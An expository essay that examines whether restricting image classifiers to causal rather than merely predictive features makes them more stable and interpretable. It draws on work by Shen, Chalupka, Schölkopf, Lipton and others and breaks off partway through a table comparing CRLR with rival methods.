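# Causal features, predictive features and the interpretability of image classifiers

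## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "cat". Engineers train one by showing it many pictures that people have labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier may rely on anything in a picture that helps to predict the label, including things that have little to do with the object. Some researchers therefore propose restricting classifiers to features that are causally related to the label. They expect such a classifier to keep working when conditions change and to be easier for people to understand.

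### The dog in the snow

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, illustrate the problem with a dog classifier. Most of the dogs in its training pictures stand on grass. The classifier recognizes another dog on grass but fails on a dog in snow, because training has put a high weight on grass and the new picture has none.

A *feature* is any quantity that a classifier can compute from an image and use, anything from a pattern of pixels to "has a nose". The presence of grass is one example. The *label* is the answer the classifier should give. Two quantities *correlate* when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. Suppose the training set holds 100 pictures of dogs, 90 of them on grass, and 100 pictures of cats, 10 of them on grass. Then 90 of the 100 pictures with grass show a dog. Grass is therefore a *predictive feature*,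 which means that using it helps accuracy on data like the training data, whatever the reason it correlates with the label.

The reason a feature correlates with the label matters once the data change. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a paper about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a *confounder*, a common cause of both. A walk in the park is a plausible confounder for the dog pictures, since it puts both the dog and the grass in the picture. Data collection can produce the same correlation, for instance if whoever assembled the set preferred outdoor shots of dogs. A feature that correlates with the label only through a shared cause or through the selection of the data is a *spurious feature*.

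An *intervention* separates these cases. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. For example, laying turf under an animal before photographing it would not change whether it is a cat or a dog.

A *structural causal model* puts the same idea into equations. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, define it as a set of observed variables, a set of noise variables with a probability distribution, and one function per observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and noise. For the dog pictures a small model might read:

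- walk = u₁
- dog = f(walk, u₂)
- grass = g(walk, u₃)
- nose = h(dog, u₄)

The model's graph has arrows from the walk to the dog and to the grass, and from the dog to the nose. Intervening to set grass to 1 means replacing the third equation with "grass = 1", which is written do(grass = 1). The average causal effect of grass on dog is E[dog | do(grass = 1)] − E[dog | do(grass = 0)], where E is the average over many pictures. This effect is zero in the model because grass does not appear in the equation for dog. The same comparison without intervention gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the 200 training pictures.

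Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describe a causal ladder with three rungs. Questions about correlation are on the lowest rung, questions about intervention are on the second, and *counterfactual* questions are on the top. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a particular picture would have received a different label if the ground in it had been white. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one.

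If the dog's nose is painted out, the picture still shows a dog, so by the measure just given the nose has no effect on the label either. It is an *anticausal feature*, an effect of what the label names. Researchers dispute whether anything in a picture can cause its label, and they use "causal feature" for different relations. Shen and colleagues define a causal variable as a direct cause of the outcome, though they also give a dog's nose and fur as examples. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, a survey by Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), includes the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Statisticians call this collection the label's *Markov blanket*, and call the other causes of its effects its "spouses".

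An *environment* is one setting in which people collect data, such as one hospital or one kind of background. A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines this more precisely: once the value of the feature is known, knowing the environment adds no information about the label. Grass is not invariant if it helps predict the animal in one environment but not at a ski resort that supplies 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of cats, with five of each on grass. A nose detector that fires on 90 of 100 dogs and 10 of 100 cats in both environments is invariant, because 90% of the pictures on which it fires show dogs in each. But if the resort supplies 10 dogs and 90 cats instead, the detector fires on nine of each, so only half of those pictures show dogs, even though it still fires at the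 same rate for each animal. Whether a feature is invariant therefore depends on what differs between the environments. An invariant feature also need not be a cause of the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* allows the label's causes, effects and spouses (other causes of its effects) all to count as stable.

### Two promises in one sentence

Writers often claim that causal features make classifiers both more stable and more interpretable. *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, sought causal knowledge to "improve the interpretability and stability of machine learning algorithms". Stability here means that the relation between feature and label will hold in new conditions, whereas interpretability means that people will understand the classifier better.

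Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based Feature Selection*, list stability and interpretability separately and illustrate both with one example. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer in patient records because smoking causes both. They argue that smokers now take care to avoid stains, so a model that learned to use yellow fingers from old records will predict badly today, while one based on smoking will not. They also say that smoking is a reasonable interpretation of lung cancer and yellow fingers are not. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, reports that the idea that causal modelling can lead to more invariant or robust models is entering the mainstream, but this idea concerns only stability.

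Either promise could hold without the other. For example, a classifier might use an intricate statistic of fur texture, spread over thousands of pixels, to identify dogs. The statistic might identify dogs reliably on grass, in snow and indoors, and still mean nothing to anyone who looked at it. For Joshi and colleagues, whether a feature inside a model is interpretable at all is an empirical question that needs its own evidence.

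Readable features that fail are easier to find. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. That rule is easy to understand, and it was accurate on the data because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, those patients would have received less of it and the rule would have stopped being true. Similar cases occur in image classification. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for putting a classifier's cues into words, describes a classifier that labels daisies by responding to background vegetation, an easily understood cue, rather than to the form of the flower.

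### What would count as interpretable?

Interpretability has no agreed definition, and Lipton argues that any claim about it needs a specific definition to be meaningful. The case for causal features depends heavily on which definition is used.

On a strict reading, people understand a classifier if they can follow its computation. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person could work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A short decision tree is simulatable, but a neural network with millions of parameters is not. Preventing the network from using the background of an image would not make it simulatable, because the calculation that turns dog pixels into "dog" would be just as long.

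A weaker demand is that the model's parts have names. Lipton calls this *decomposability*, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Grass" meets this demand as well as "nose" and "fur" do. Named parts can also mislead, because the weight on a well-named input need not have a fixed meaning. Lipton notes that a linear model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

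Other definitions concern what people can do with their understanding. One, included in Moraffah and colleagues' 2020 survey, is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. Someone who knows that a classifier responds to grass can predict its answers very well, including the wrong ones. A related test is whether people can find the error. Lipton suggests that explanations of decisions affecting people should rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to contest them. The explanation "It answered 'dog' because of the lawn" does well by this standard because a sceptic can test it with a picture of an empty lawn. Auditors hope to find spurious features that people can recognise, and a classifier that relies on such a feature may be easier to correct than one whose features are sound but obscure.

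Lipton lists causality among the things people *want* from interpretability, together with trust, informativeness, fair and ethical decisions, and *transferability*, the capacity to carry over to unfamiliar situations. On his account, none of these is part of what makes a model interpretable. Researchers read a model hoping to find clues about causes, which they can then test by experiment. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, likewise call causal inference related to interpretable machine learning but distinct from it, and observe that interpretable models generally describe relationships that are not causal. The argument for causal features goes in the opposite direction, from causes to understanding. It may be right, but it needs separate support, because people's hope of learning about causes from readable models is not evidence for it.

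One definition of interpretability does mention causes. Moraffah and colleagues cite a proposal to measure interpretability by how well people can grasp what caused a decision. But a cause of the classifier's decision differs from a cause of the label. Grass causes the dog classifier to answer "dog" without being a cause of the label.

"Stability" is ambiguous too. *Feature stability* is how well a feature's relation to the label survives a change of environment, and advocates of causal features claim this kind of stability for them. *Explanation stability* is how little an explanation of a model changes after resampling the data, retraining the model or slightly altering the input. Murdoch and colleagues treat explanation stability as a precondition for trust, and argue that nobody should interpret a part of a model that shifts under small, appropriate changes to the data or the model. Lipton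 gives saliency maps as an example of unstable explanations. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that would most influence the output if they changed, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Either property can occur without the other. Engineers might retrain the grass classifier ten times and get "grass" as the explanation every time, even though grass is an unreliable feature. Another classifier might use noses, and so keep working on pictures taken in the snow, while its saliency maps vary erratically from one picture to the next.

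### Why expect causal features to be easier to understand?

The strong form of the claim is that causal features are both more interpretable and more stable, with little qualification. In their 2024 survey, Moraffah and colleagues say that traditional methods of interpretation pick out features that merely correlate with the outcome, "providing a falsified sense of importance", and that causal interpretability avoids this. They are a little more careful about stability, writing that "causal features tend to remain stable across varied domains". Shen and colleagues list making predictive models "more explainable" as a notable merit of causality. Three reasons, of unequal strength, are behind the claim about interpretability.

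One argument is that there will be fewer features. In *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, Yu, Liu and Li (2018) state that searching for the Markov blanket can yield a smaller set than classical selection does, and hence models that are more interpretable and more robust. In their example, the Markov blanket of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics (causes), coughing and fatigue (effects), and allergy (a spouse, since it also causes coughing). Once these five values are known, the other variables in the example add no information about the cancer.

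Shorter lists are easier to read, but any method that drops features has this benefit. Simple statistical penalties that push most of a model's weights to zero also shorten the list, and they use no causal information. Yu and colleagues show that causal and non-causal selection share an objective, because the Markov blanket is in theory also the best set of features for prediction. On this usage, "causal" and "predictive" features are not opposites. The theory also assumes that the data include every common cause of two or more of the variables, but photographs seldom record why someone took them. If the walk in the park is missing from the data and the nose detector is imperfect, grass still gives information about the dog that no other recorded feature does, so it stays in the set.

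Another reason is that causal features will lie on the object. Shen and colleagues say that a classifier restricted to causal features can explain why it calls something a dog by pointing to the nose and the fur. The 2024 survey reports a similar division of visual features into core ones, which are always part of the object, and spurious ones, which are everything else. This division is practical because a person can check where a feature lies by looking, but location is a rough guide to causation. For example, a collar sits on the dog, but it correlates with dogs because owners buy collars for them.

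The remaining reason is that causal features match the reasons people would give themselves. The yellow fingers example rests on this idea, and the 2024 survey gives a parallel from hiring, where a degree from a prestigious university predicts success at work but the skills behind it matter more. People may well find such reasons more satisfying. But "smoking causes lung cancer" is an explanation of lung cancer. If a model relies on yellow fingers, the correct explanation of its prediction is "yellow fingers", even though they don't cause the disease. Murdoch and colleagues use the term *descriptive accuracy* for the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned. An explanation that cited smoking would sound better to a doctor but would be false of the model. The argument from human reasons therefore works only for a classifier that uses the causal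 features, and even then only a test with readers could confirm that they find the explanation more satisfying.

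## Can an image contain causes of its own label?

Whether an image can contain causes of its own label depends on whether the label records a person's response to the image or a fact about the scene in front of the camera. Painting over the nose in a photograph of a dog may change the answer of a person who sees only the photograph, but it doesn't change the dog. Researchers have built theories on each interpretation of the label, and have used handwritten digits as an example of both.

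### Changing the picture

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines the causes in an image by experiment. It considers a behaviour T of a perceiving system, such as a person's yes or no answer to a question about a picture, or whether a neuron fires. A *visual manipulation*, written man(I = i), replaces the image I with picture i and changes nothing else. A feature causes the behaviour if changing the feature in this way changes the probability of the behaviour. A feature can also predict something without causing it. A barometer's needle predicts the weather, but turning the needle does not change the weather. Seeing the needle may still cause someone to pack an umbrella.

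In their model, hidden variables outside the picture generate it, and some of them may also affect the behaviour directly, which makes them confounders. Each picture i then has two probabilities attached to it:

- P(T | I = i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i), for a picture that turned up by itself
- P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h), for a picture that an experimenter put there

Here h runs over the possible values of the confounders. The formulas differ only in the last factor, because a picture that occurs naturally is evidence about the hidden variables that produced it, whereas a picture chosen by an experimenter is not. Grouping pictures by their value under the upper formula gives the *observational partition*, and grouping them by their value under the lower formula gives the *causal partition*. The *visual cause*, C, is the variable that records which class of the causal partition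 a picture belongs to.

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with small black-and-white pictures. Each picture has a vertical bar if a hidden fair coin, H1, lands heads, and a horizontal bar if a second hidden fair coin, H2, lands heads. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on H1, but not on the vertical bar. Suppose, for illustration, that P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5h + 0.3H1, where h is now 1 if the picture contains a horizontal bar and H1 is 1 for heads.

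| Bars in the picture | P(T = 1), picture as found | P(T = 1), picture supplied by an experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

In unaltered pictures, a vertical bar means that H1 landed heads, which adds 0.3. Drawing a vertical bar does not affect the coin, which still lands heads half the time and adds 0.15 on average, whatever the picture contains. There are therefore four observational classes but only two causal classes, which are distinguished by the horizontal bar alone. The vertical bar is a *spurious correlate*, Chalupka and colleagues' term for a variable that distinguishes observational classes within a causal class. A classifier trained on unaltered pictures would use both bars, which would make it more accurate on such pictures.

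Finding the causal classes by brute force would take an experiment on every possible picture, and a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The *Causal Coarsening Theorem* states that in almost all models of this kind, pictures that share an observational class also share a causal class. The causal partition can therefore merge observational classes but never split one, so one experiment per observational class is enough, which means four for the bars. Two pictures with different causal effects can have the same observed probability only if the confounders offset the difference exactly. Chalupka and colleagues write this coincidence as a polynomial equation in the model's parameters and show that its solutions take up zero volume in parameter space.

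There are exceptions. If both coefficients in the example are 0.4, the four observed probabilities become 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. A picture with only a vertical bar and a picture with only a horizontal bar are then in the same observational class, but the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 when an experimenter supplies the pictures. The result of testing either picture would therefore be wrong for the other. Chalupka and colleagues include similar counterexamples in an appendix and note that they needed careful tuning. However, they also describe the two bars in their own example as equally strongly correlated with T. Taken literally, and with two independent fair coins, that description means the two middle probabilities are equal, as they are here.

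Near ties are a more practical worry. With coefficients of 0.41 and 0.39 the theorem holds, but the two middle classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and telling them apart would take thousands of observations of each.

Removing the spurious correlate also does not remove all confounding. Chalupka and colleagues describe a picture that is either all white or all black, where a hidden variable affects both the colour and the behaviour. Suppose the hidden variable is a fair coin that makes the picture white 90% of the time on heads and 10% of the time on tails. The behaviour (T = 1) has probability 0.1, plus 0.5 if the picture is white and 0.3 if the coin lands heads. The behaviour then occurs with 87% of naturally occurring white pictures, but with only 75% of white pictures supplied by an experimenter. Colour is the only feature in the picture and a real cause of T, yet part of its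 predictive power comes from the coin. In a new environment where the coin no longer influenced the colour, the 87% would drop to 75%, so a causal feature can have an unstable relation to the label.

Chalupka and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure. They take one picture from each observational class, measure its effect by experiment, give every other picture in the class the same causal value, and train a neural network on the result. They use the network to build a *manipulator function*, which takes a picture and returns the most similar picture with a different causal effect. They show these altered pictures to the perceiving system and add its responses to the training data for the next round.

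In the first round, almost 40% of the alterations to the bar pictures failed to change the cause. By the twentieth round about 6% failed, and the manipulator added or removed horizontal bars while leaving vertical bars alone. The early failure rate was high even though the network had already trained on causal values, because it had seen only unaltered pictures, and these did not determine how it should treat altered ones.

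A more realistic test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with human judgement as the behaviour. Ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images to make them become its digit or stop being it. Five online annotators typed the digit they saw in each of the 10,000 altered images, or a question mark, and the majority answer was used. The error fell over the rounds, but the alterations grew larger, because people don't see a 9 as a 0 until whole strokes have changed.

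The theory depends on the assumptions that the behaviour comes after the picture and that the picture in no way represents the behaviour. A photograph of a dog satisfies both if T is a stranger's later answer "dog", but neither if T is the presence of the dog, because the dog was there before the photograph and shaped its pixels.

Chalupka and colleagues add that MNIST, like any standard vision dataset, is "already causal data", because people assigned the labels in an experimental setting and not "in nature". If an annotator sees only the picture, a hidden walk in the park can affect the label only through what the picture shows. With no confounder acting on the label, the two probabilities are equal for every picture, and no feature is a spurious correlate.

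### Working back from effect to cause

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, also use a handwritten digit as their example, but they treat the label as the cause and the image as its effect. Someone intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand that produces the image. A classifier that reads the digit therefore predicts a cause from its effect, which they call *anticausal prediction*. They call predicting an effect from its cause *causal prediction*. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, extend the idea to most machine learning tasks, with labels as causes and observations as effects.

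The causal direction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), the distribution of the cause. In their example, the basic machinery that splices genetic material may be much the same in different species even though the genomes it processes differ.

Let X be the image and Y the label. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and there is no reason to expect it to change when the mix of images changes. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), which describes how each kind of animal produces pictures. The classifier needs P(Y | X), which by Bayes' rule is P(X | Y)P(Y)/P(X) and so depends on how common each label is. This is why the nose detector at the ski resort became less reliable once most of the animals there were cats. Someone who knows the new proportions can correct for this by keeping the old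 P(X | Y) and putting the new P(Y) into Bayes' rule, which gives the correct probabilities without labelling any new pictures.

Schölkopf and colleagues also derived a prediction about *semi-supervised learning*, in which a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs contains no information about P(Y | X), so unlabelled examples should not help. If the label causes the input, they may help. For instance, unlabelled pictures of cats and dogs might form two clusters, and the boundary between the classes would probably run through the gap between them.

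To check this, they reanalysed published results. Among 26 classification datasets, unlabelled data did not significantly improve results on the three they judged causal, but it helped on several they judged anticausal or confounded. In a comparison of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and changed it little on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

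These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement, although they did so before the analysis for the numerical comparison. They call the work preliminary. The classification result also groups confounded datasets with anticausal ones, so it cannot show that the difference arises because the label causes the input. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeats the prediction in much the same form and cites further theoretical work.

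### The annotator or the animal

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats an image as a cause of its label if editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. The paper applies this test to photographs of skin lesions, where the answer can differ even for identical photographs, depending on how they were labelled. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it. The biopsy result stands in for the disease, which affects how the skin looks, so the task is anticausal. If a doctor looks at the lesion in the photograph and labels it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing the photograph could change the label, so the task is causal.

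A dog's nose can be a causal or an anticausal feature, depending on what the label is. If the label is an annotator's response, the nose is a causal feature in any image where painting it out would change that response. If the label is the animal itself, the nose is an anticausal feature, because the dog caused it to appear in the image. Choosing between these descriptions requires finding out how the label was produced, which can't be determined from the pixels or from the word "dog" in the dataset.

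It can be hard to tell whether an image contains the causes of its label. Castro and colleagues consider labels taken from radiologists' reports, where the radiologist's conclusion may rest partly on blood tests that the scan does not contain. They also consider brain tumours outlined by hand, a task they classify as causal. They warn that a model trained on such outlines learns to copy one particular way of drawing them, not to find the true extent of the tumour. A classifier that learns the causes of a label therefore learns how people assigned it, including their mistakes.

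*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) makes the disagreement over photographs and digits explicit in its closing dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf described digit recognition as anticausal. Eric replies that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal because the machine predicts human annotations from pixels. Irma grants the point but brings up an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. Both can be right about their own examples because they are talking about different labels.

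Other researchers argue that neither the image nor the label causes the other. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, imagine a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it. Breaking part of the camera's sensor changes the picture but not the label, and distracting the photographer may change the label but not the picture. They conclude that hidden factors in the scene cause both. The object's shape affects both the picture and the label, while the background affects only the picture. Shape and background correlate, since desks tend to stand in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but a desk moved into a bedroom is still labelled a desk.

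*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also arrives at a hidden common cause, but by different reasoning. It considers the arguments for either causal direction in digit recognition reasonable but not convincing, and proposes a structure general enough to include both.

The argument from the broken camera works because the photographer saw the scene. An annotator who has only the file would see the damaged image and might label it differently. So this answer also depends on who labelled the image and what they could see. According to Liu and colleagues, the cause of the label is the object's shape, which is outside the image, so a classifier can only infer it. They show a scrawled digit that could be a 3 or a 5. The best guess depends on how common each digit is, which may differ between environments even if people write 3s and 5s the same way in all of them.

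If human labels make image classification causal, a classifier's reliance on grass needs another explanation. Anyone who sees a dog clearly will say "dog" whatever the ground looks like, so grass adds no information about the label once the whole picture is known. Eric and Irma conclude that ordinary training has a good chance of success when annotators agree and label in the same way in every environment. They add that training may still fail if pictures from a new environment lie outside the range of the training pictures, there are too few examples, or the model is too simple. Spurious cues are also often easier to detect than the object. For example, a large green texture may be enough to suggest a cow.

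Schölkopf and colleagues express a similar reservation about causal prediction in general. Even if the true P(Y | X) stays the same, a rule learned from finite data may fit it only where training examples were plentiful. Pictures of dogs in snow were scarce, so the classifier could rely on grass and still make few errors in training. It can then fail on dogs in snow without any change in how pictures cause answers. Showing that the task is causal therefore does not guarantee that a trained classifier will be stable.

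### Looking for the arrow in the data

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) studies causal relations between objects in a scene. It points out that its interventions remove objects from the world, whereas Chalupka and colleagues studied the labelling process. If a bridge vanished, the car on it could not stay where it was, but the bridge would remain if the car were removed. The bridge therefore causes the presence of the car. Over a collection of photographs, one kind of object causes the presence of another if removing the first would make the second disappear in sufficiently more pictures than removing the second would make the first disappear. The paper calls a feature causal if it causes the object's presence in the scene, and anticausal if the object causes the feature's presence.

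On this reading, asphalt is a causal feature for cars, because roads bring cars, and wheels are anticausal. If a lawn attracts dogs, the lawn is a causal feature for dogs and the nose is anticausal. Following the usual advice to keep only causal features would then mean keeping the lawn and discarding the nose. Lopez-Paz and colleagues do not recommend this, and suggest that anticausal features may help to detect objects whatever their surroundings. A 2016 preprint of their study gives the example of a car sinking in the ocean. A system meant to help save the driver should recognise the car even though there is no road.

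Researchers cannot remove bridges from scenes already photographed, so they look for signs of causal direction in the statistics. For example, let X be spread evenly between 0 and 10, and let Y be X plus noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. At every value of X, Y ranges over an interval of width 2, but the range of X varies with Y. If Y is 5, X may lie anywhere from 4 to 6, but if Y is 10.5, X must lie between 9.5 and 10. The noise is independent of X but not of Y, and this asymmetry shows that X is the cause, provided that the noise was added in this simple way. If X and the noise both follow a bell curve and the relation is a straight line, there is no such asymmetry, and the data fit both directions equally well.

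Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a neural network, the *Neural Causation Coefficient*, to recognise many kinds of trace at once. It takes a whole scatterplot as input. One part of the network turns each point into a list of numbers, the program averages these lists, and another part turns the average into a score between 0 (X causes Y) and 1 (Y causes X). They trained it on artificial scatterplots made from random curves and random noise, so the right answer was always known. On a benchmark of 100 real pairs of variables with known causal direction, the network was right for 79%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method and about 50% for guessing.

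They then applied it to 99,309 everyday photographs and 20 categories of object, including dogs, cars and sofas. An existing image network computed 512 feature scores for each photograph, and another network used these to score each category. For each feature and category, they used the coefficient to judge from a scatterplot of the two scores whether the feature looked more like a cause or an effect of the object.

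Separately, they measured where each feature was located. The photographs came with *bounding boxes*, rectangles drawn around the objects. To calculate a feature's object ratio, they blacked out the inside of the boxes and added up how much the feature's score changed, relative to its usual size. For its context ratio, they blacked out everything outside the boxes instead. They expected anticausal features to have high object ratios, because many of the things an object brings into a scene are its own parts. They expected no clear pattern for context, because it includes both causes and effects of an object. The context of a car, for example, includes asphalt, a cause, and the car's shadow, an effect.

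As predicted, in all 20 categories the 1% of features that looked most anticausal (about five of the 512) had a higher average object ratio than the 1% that looked most causal. With the top 20% of each, the difference held in 16 categories. Context ratios showed no consistent pattern. Replacing the network's coefficient with ordinary correlation made the effect disappear, so the network was detecting something that correlation misses.

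Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. That figure treats the categories as independent, but they all share the same photographs and the same 512 features, so the real probability is likely higher.

A larger uncertainty is what the coefficient detected. The program computes the category scores from the feature scores, so inside it the influence always runs from feature to category, even where the coefficient classified the relation as anticausal. Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat both scores as stand-ins for things in the scene and assume that a statistical pattern between the scores reflects a causal relation between those things. They had no list of true causes and effects to test this assumption, so they relied on the match with location. The study is evidence that photographs contain some statistical signal related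 to causal direction, but it does not establish the direction for any particular feature.

### Causes without names

None of these definitions requires that a person be able to describe a causal feature. The horizontal bar has a simple name because Chalupka and colleagues designed the example that way. Their method produces a neural network that assigns a number to each picture, and even for the bars this network had a hidden layer of 100 units. Lopez-Paz and colleagues took their 512 features from inside an image network, and these features had no names. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the entire image as the effect of the writer's intention.

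The gap between cause and description is wider when annotators are reliable. In the digit experiment, Chalupka and colleagues assume that people either always or never see a 7 in a given image. This leaves only two causal classes, images that people call a 7 and images that they do not, and the visual cause is which class an image belongs to. By the same reasoning, the visual cause of the answer "dog" is that the picture looks like a dog to people.

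A classifier that computed this feature perfectly would agree with the annotators on every possible picture, in snow or on grass, as long as people kept labelling the same way. It would be very stable, but we couldn't tell from the feature's definition how the classifier would reach its answers, because the definition doesn't include parts such as noses or fur. Painting out the nose may not even change the picture's class if the ears, fur and tail are still visible.

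The manipulator function comes closer to an explanation because it produces pairs of pictures that a person can compare. Someone who sees a horizontal bar appear whenever the predicted effect changes can guess what the network responds to. The comparison is less clear when features share pixels. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of a picture whose average brightness is the cause and whose shapes are the spurious correlate, and note that it may be impossible to change one without the other. Their manipulator searches for the closest picture with the desired effect and does not check whether the spurious correlate has changed. The manipulator was also never tested as an explanation. The annotators typed the digits they saw, and nobody asked them what the network had learned or what it would answer next.

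## What did direct comparisons of causal and predictive features find?

After posing the problem of the dog in the snow, Shen and colleagues built a classifier meant to rely on causal features and compared it with ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. Their method, *Causally Regularized Logistic Regression* (CRLR), is a variant of *logistic regression*, which gives every feature a coefficient, adds up the coefficients of the features present in a picture and converts the total into a probability for the label. CRLR makes predictions in the same way, but gives some pictures more weight than others during training. It doesn't need pictures from the new conditions or a record of which environment each training picture came from.

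### Balancing the nose against the grass

Statisticians use *confounder balancing* to estimate the effect of a treatment that wasn't randomly assigned. Suppose the patients who took a drug were older than those who did not. A statistician can give the older untreated patients more weight until the average ages match. If the drug is then the only relevant difference between the groups, the remaining difference in recovery is its effect.

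Shen and colleagues treat a feature of a picture like the drug in a clinical trial. If the feature is a nose, pictures with a nose are the treated group and pictures without one are the control group. All other features, including grass, are possible confounders. Balancing means weighting the pictures so that these other features are equally common in both groups. The remaining difference in labels between the groups is the nose's contribution.

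Nobody knows in advance which features are causes, so every feature has to take its turn as the treatment. With n pictures and p features, separate balancing would need n × p weights, which is too many when p is large. CRLR therefore learns a single weight for each picture and uses it for all the features. Its *causal regularizer* is a penalty that measures how far the weights W are from balancing everything at once:

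B(W) = Σⱼ ‖(weighted mean of the other features where feature j is present) − (weighted mean where it is absent)‖²

A toy training set of four different pictures, two of them copied nine times, shows the penalty's effect. The nose detector in this example is perfect.

| Picture | Copies | Nose | Grass | Weight per copy before balancing | Weight per copy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
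| Dog on grass | 9 | Yes | Yes | 1/20 | 1/36 |
| Dog in snow | 1 | Yes | No | 1/20 | 1/4 |
| Cat on grass | 1 | No | Yes | 1/20 | 1/4 |
| Cat in snow | 9 | No | No | 1/20 | 1/36 |

With equal weights, 90% of the pictures with a nose have grass, compared with 10% of those without. The squared difference is 0.64. Taking grass as the treatment gives another 0.64, so B(W) is 1.28. With the new weights, pictures with grass make up half the weight in both groups, and B(W) is zero. Grass no longer predicts the label, because dogs and cats now have equal total weight among the pictures with grass, but the nose still identifies every dog.

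With these weights, the single picture of a dog in snow counts for as much as all nine copies of the dog on grass, so an error in that picture would do a lot of damage. The 20 weighted pictures are equivalent to about seven equally weighted ones by a standard formula for effective sample size, 1/ΣWᵢ². If the training set had no dog in snow, no usable weights could balance it.

In this tiny example, ordinary logistic regression could also learn to ignore the grass, given enough training. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, explain when balancing should help. With few features and plenty of data, ordinary regression can isolate each feature's contribution. With many features and limited data, analysts usually add a penalty that drops some features. The coefficients of the remaining features then absorb part of the dropped features' influence.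 How much they absorb depends on how the features correlate, so the predictions go wrong when those correlations change.

CRLR learns the picture weights W and the coefficients β together, by minimising

Σᵢ Wᵢ log(1 + exp((1 − 2Yᵢ)xᵢβ)) + λ₁B(W) + λ₂‖W‖² + λ₃‖β‖² + λ₄‖β‖₁ + λ₅(ΣᵢWᵢ − 1)²

where xᵢ lists the features of picture i and Yᵢ is 1 if the picture belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The sum at the front is the usual prediction error, with each picture counted according to its weight. The λ₂ term discourages very uneven weights. The λ₃ and λ₄ terms keep the coefficients small and set many of them to zero, and the λ₅ term stops the program from making all the weights vanish. The program holds W fixed while it improves β, then holds β fixed while it improves W, and repeats this until the total settles.

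The two purposes of W can conflict. A classifier that relies on grass makes a large error on the dog in snow, and the program can reduce the prediction error by giving that picture less weight, but balancing requires giving it more. The setting of λ₁ determines which effect is stronger.

### Ten categories in unfamiliar surroundings

For their main image test, Shen and colleagues took pictures of ten categories from a large public collection and divided each category into five contexts, which for dogs were grass, beach, car, sea and snow. They trained on pictures from three contexts, in proportions of 66%, 17% and 17%, tuned settings such as λ₁ on the fourth, and tested on the fifth.

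The features were *visual words*. A program called SURF finds distinctive spots in a picture and describes the pattern of light and dark around each one. Each group of similar patterns is one visual word, and each picture is represented by the words it contains. The comparison methods were logistic regression with and without a penalty that favours few features (the L1 penalty), a support vector machine, a small neural network, and a two-step method that selected features by confounder balancing and then applied logistic regression.

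The table compares CRLR with the best competing method on each measure. The F1 score combines the share of a category's pictures that the classifier found with the share of its positive answers that were right.

| Category | CRLR accuracy | Best rival accuracy | CRLR F1 | Best rival F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.657 | 0.629 | 0.564 | 0.414 |
| Bridge | 0.617 | 0.644 | 0.472 | 0.450 |
| Car | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.678 | 0.588 |
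| Cat | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Church | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.633 | 0.660 |
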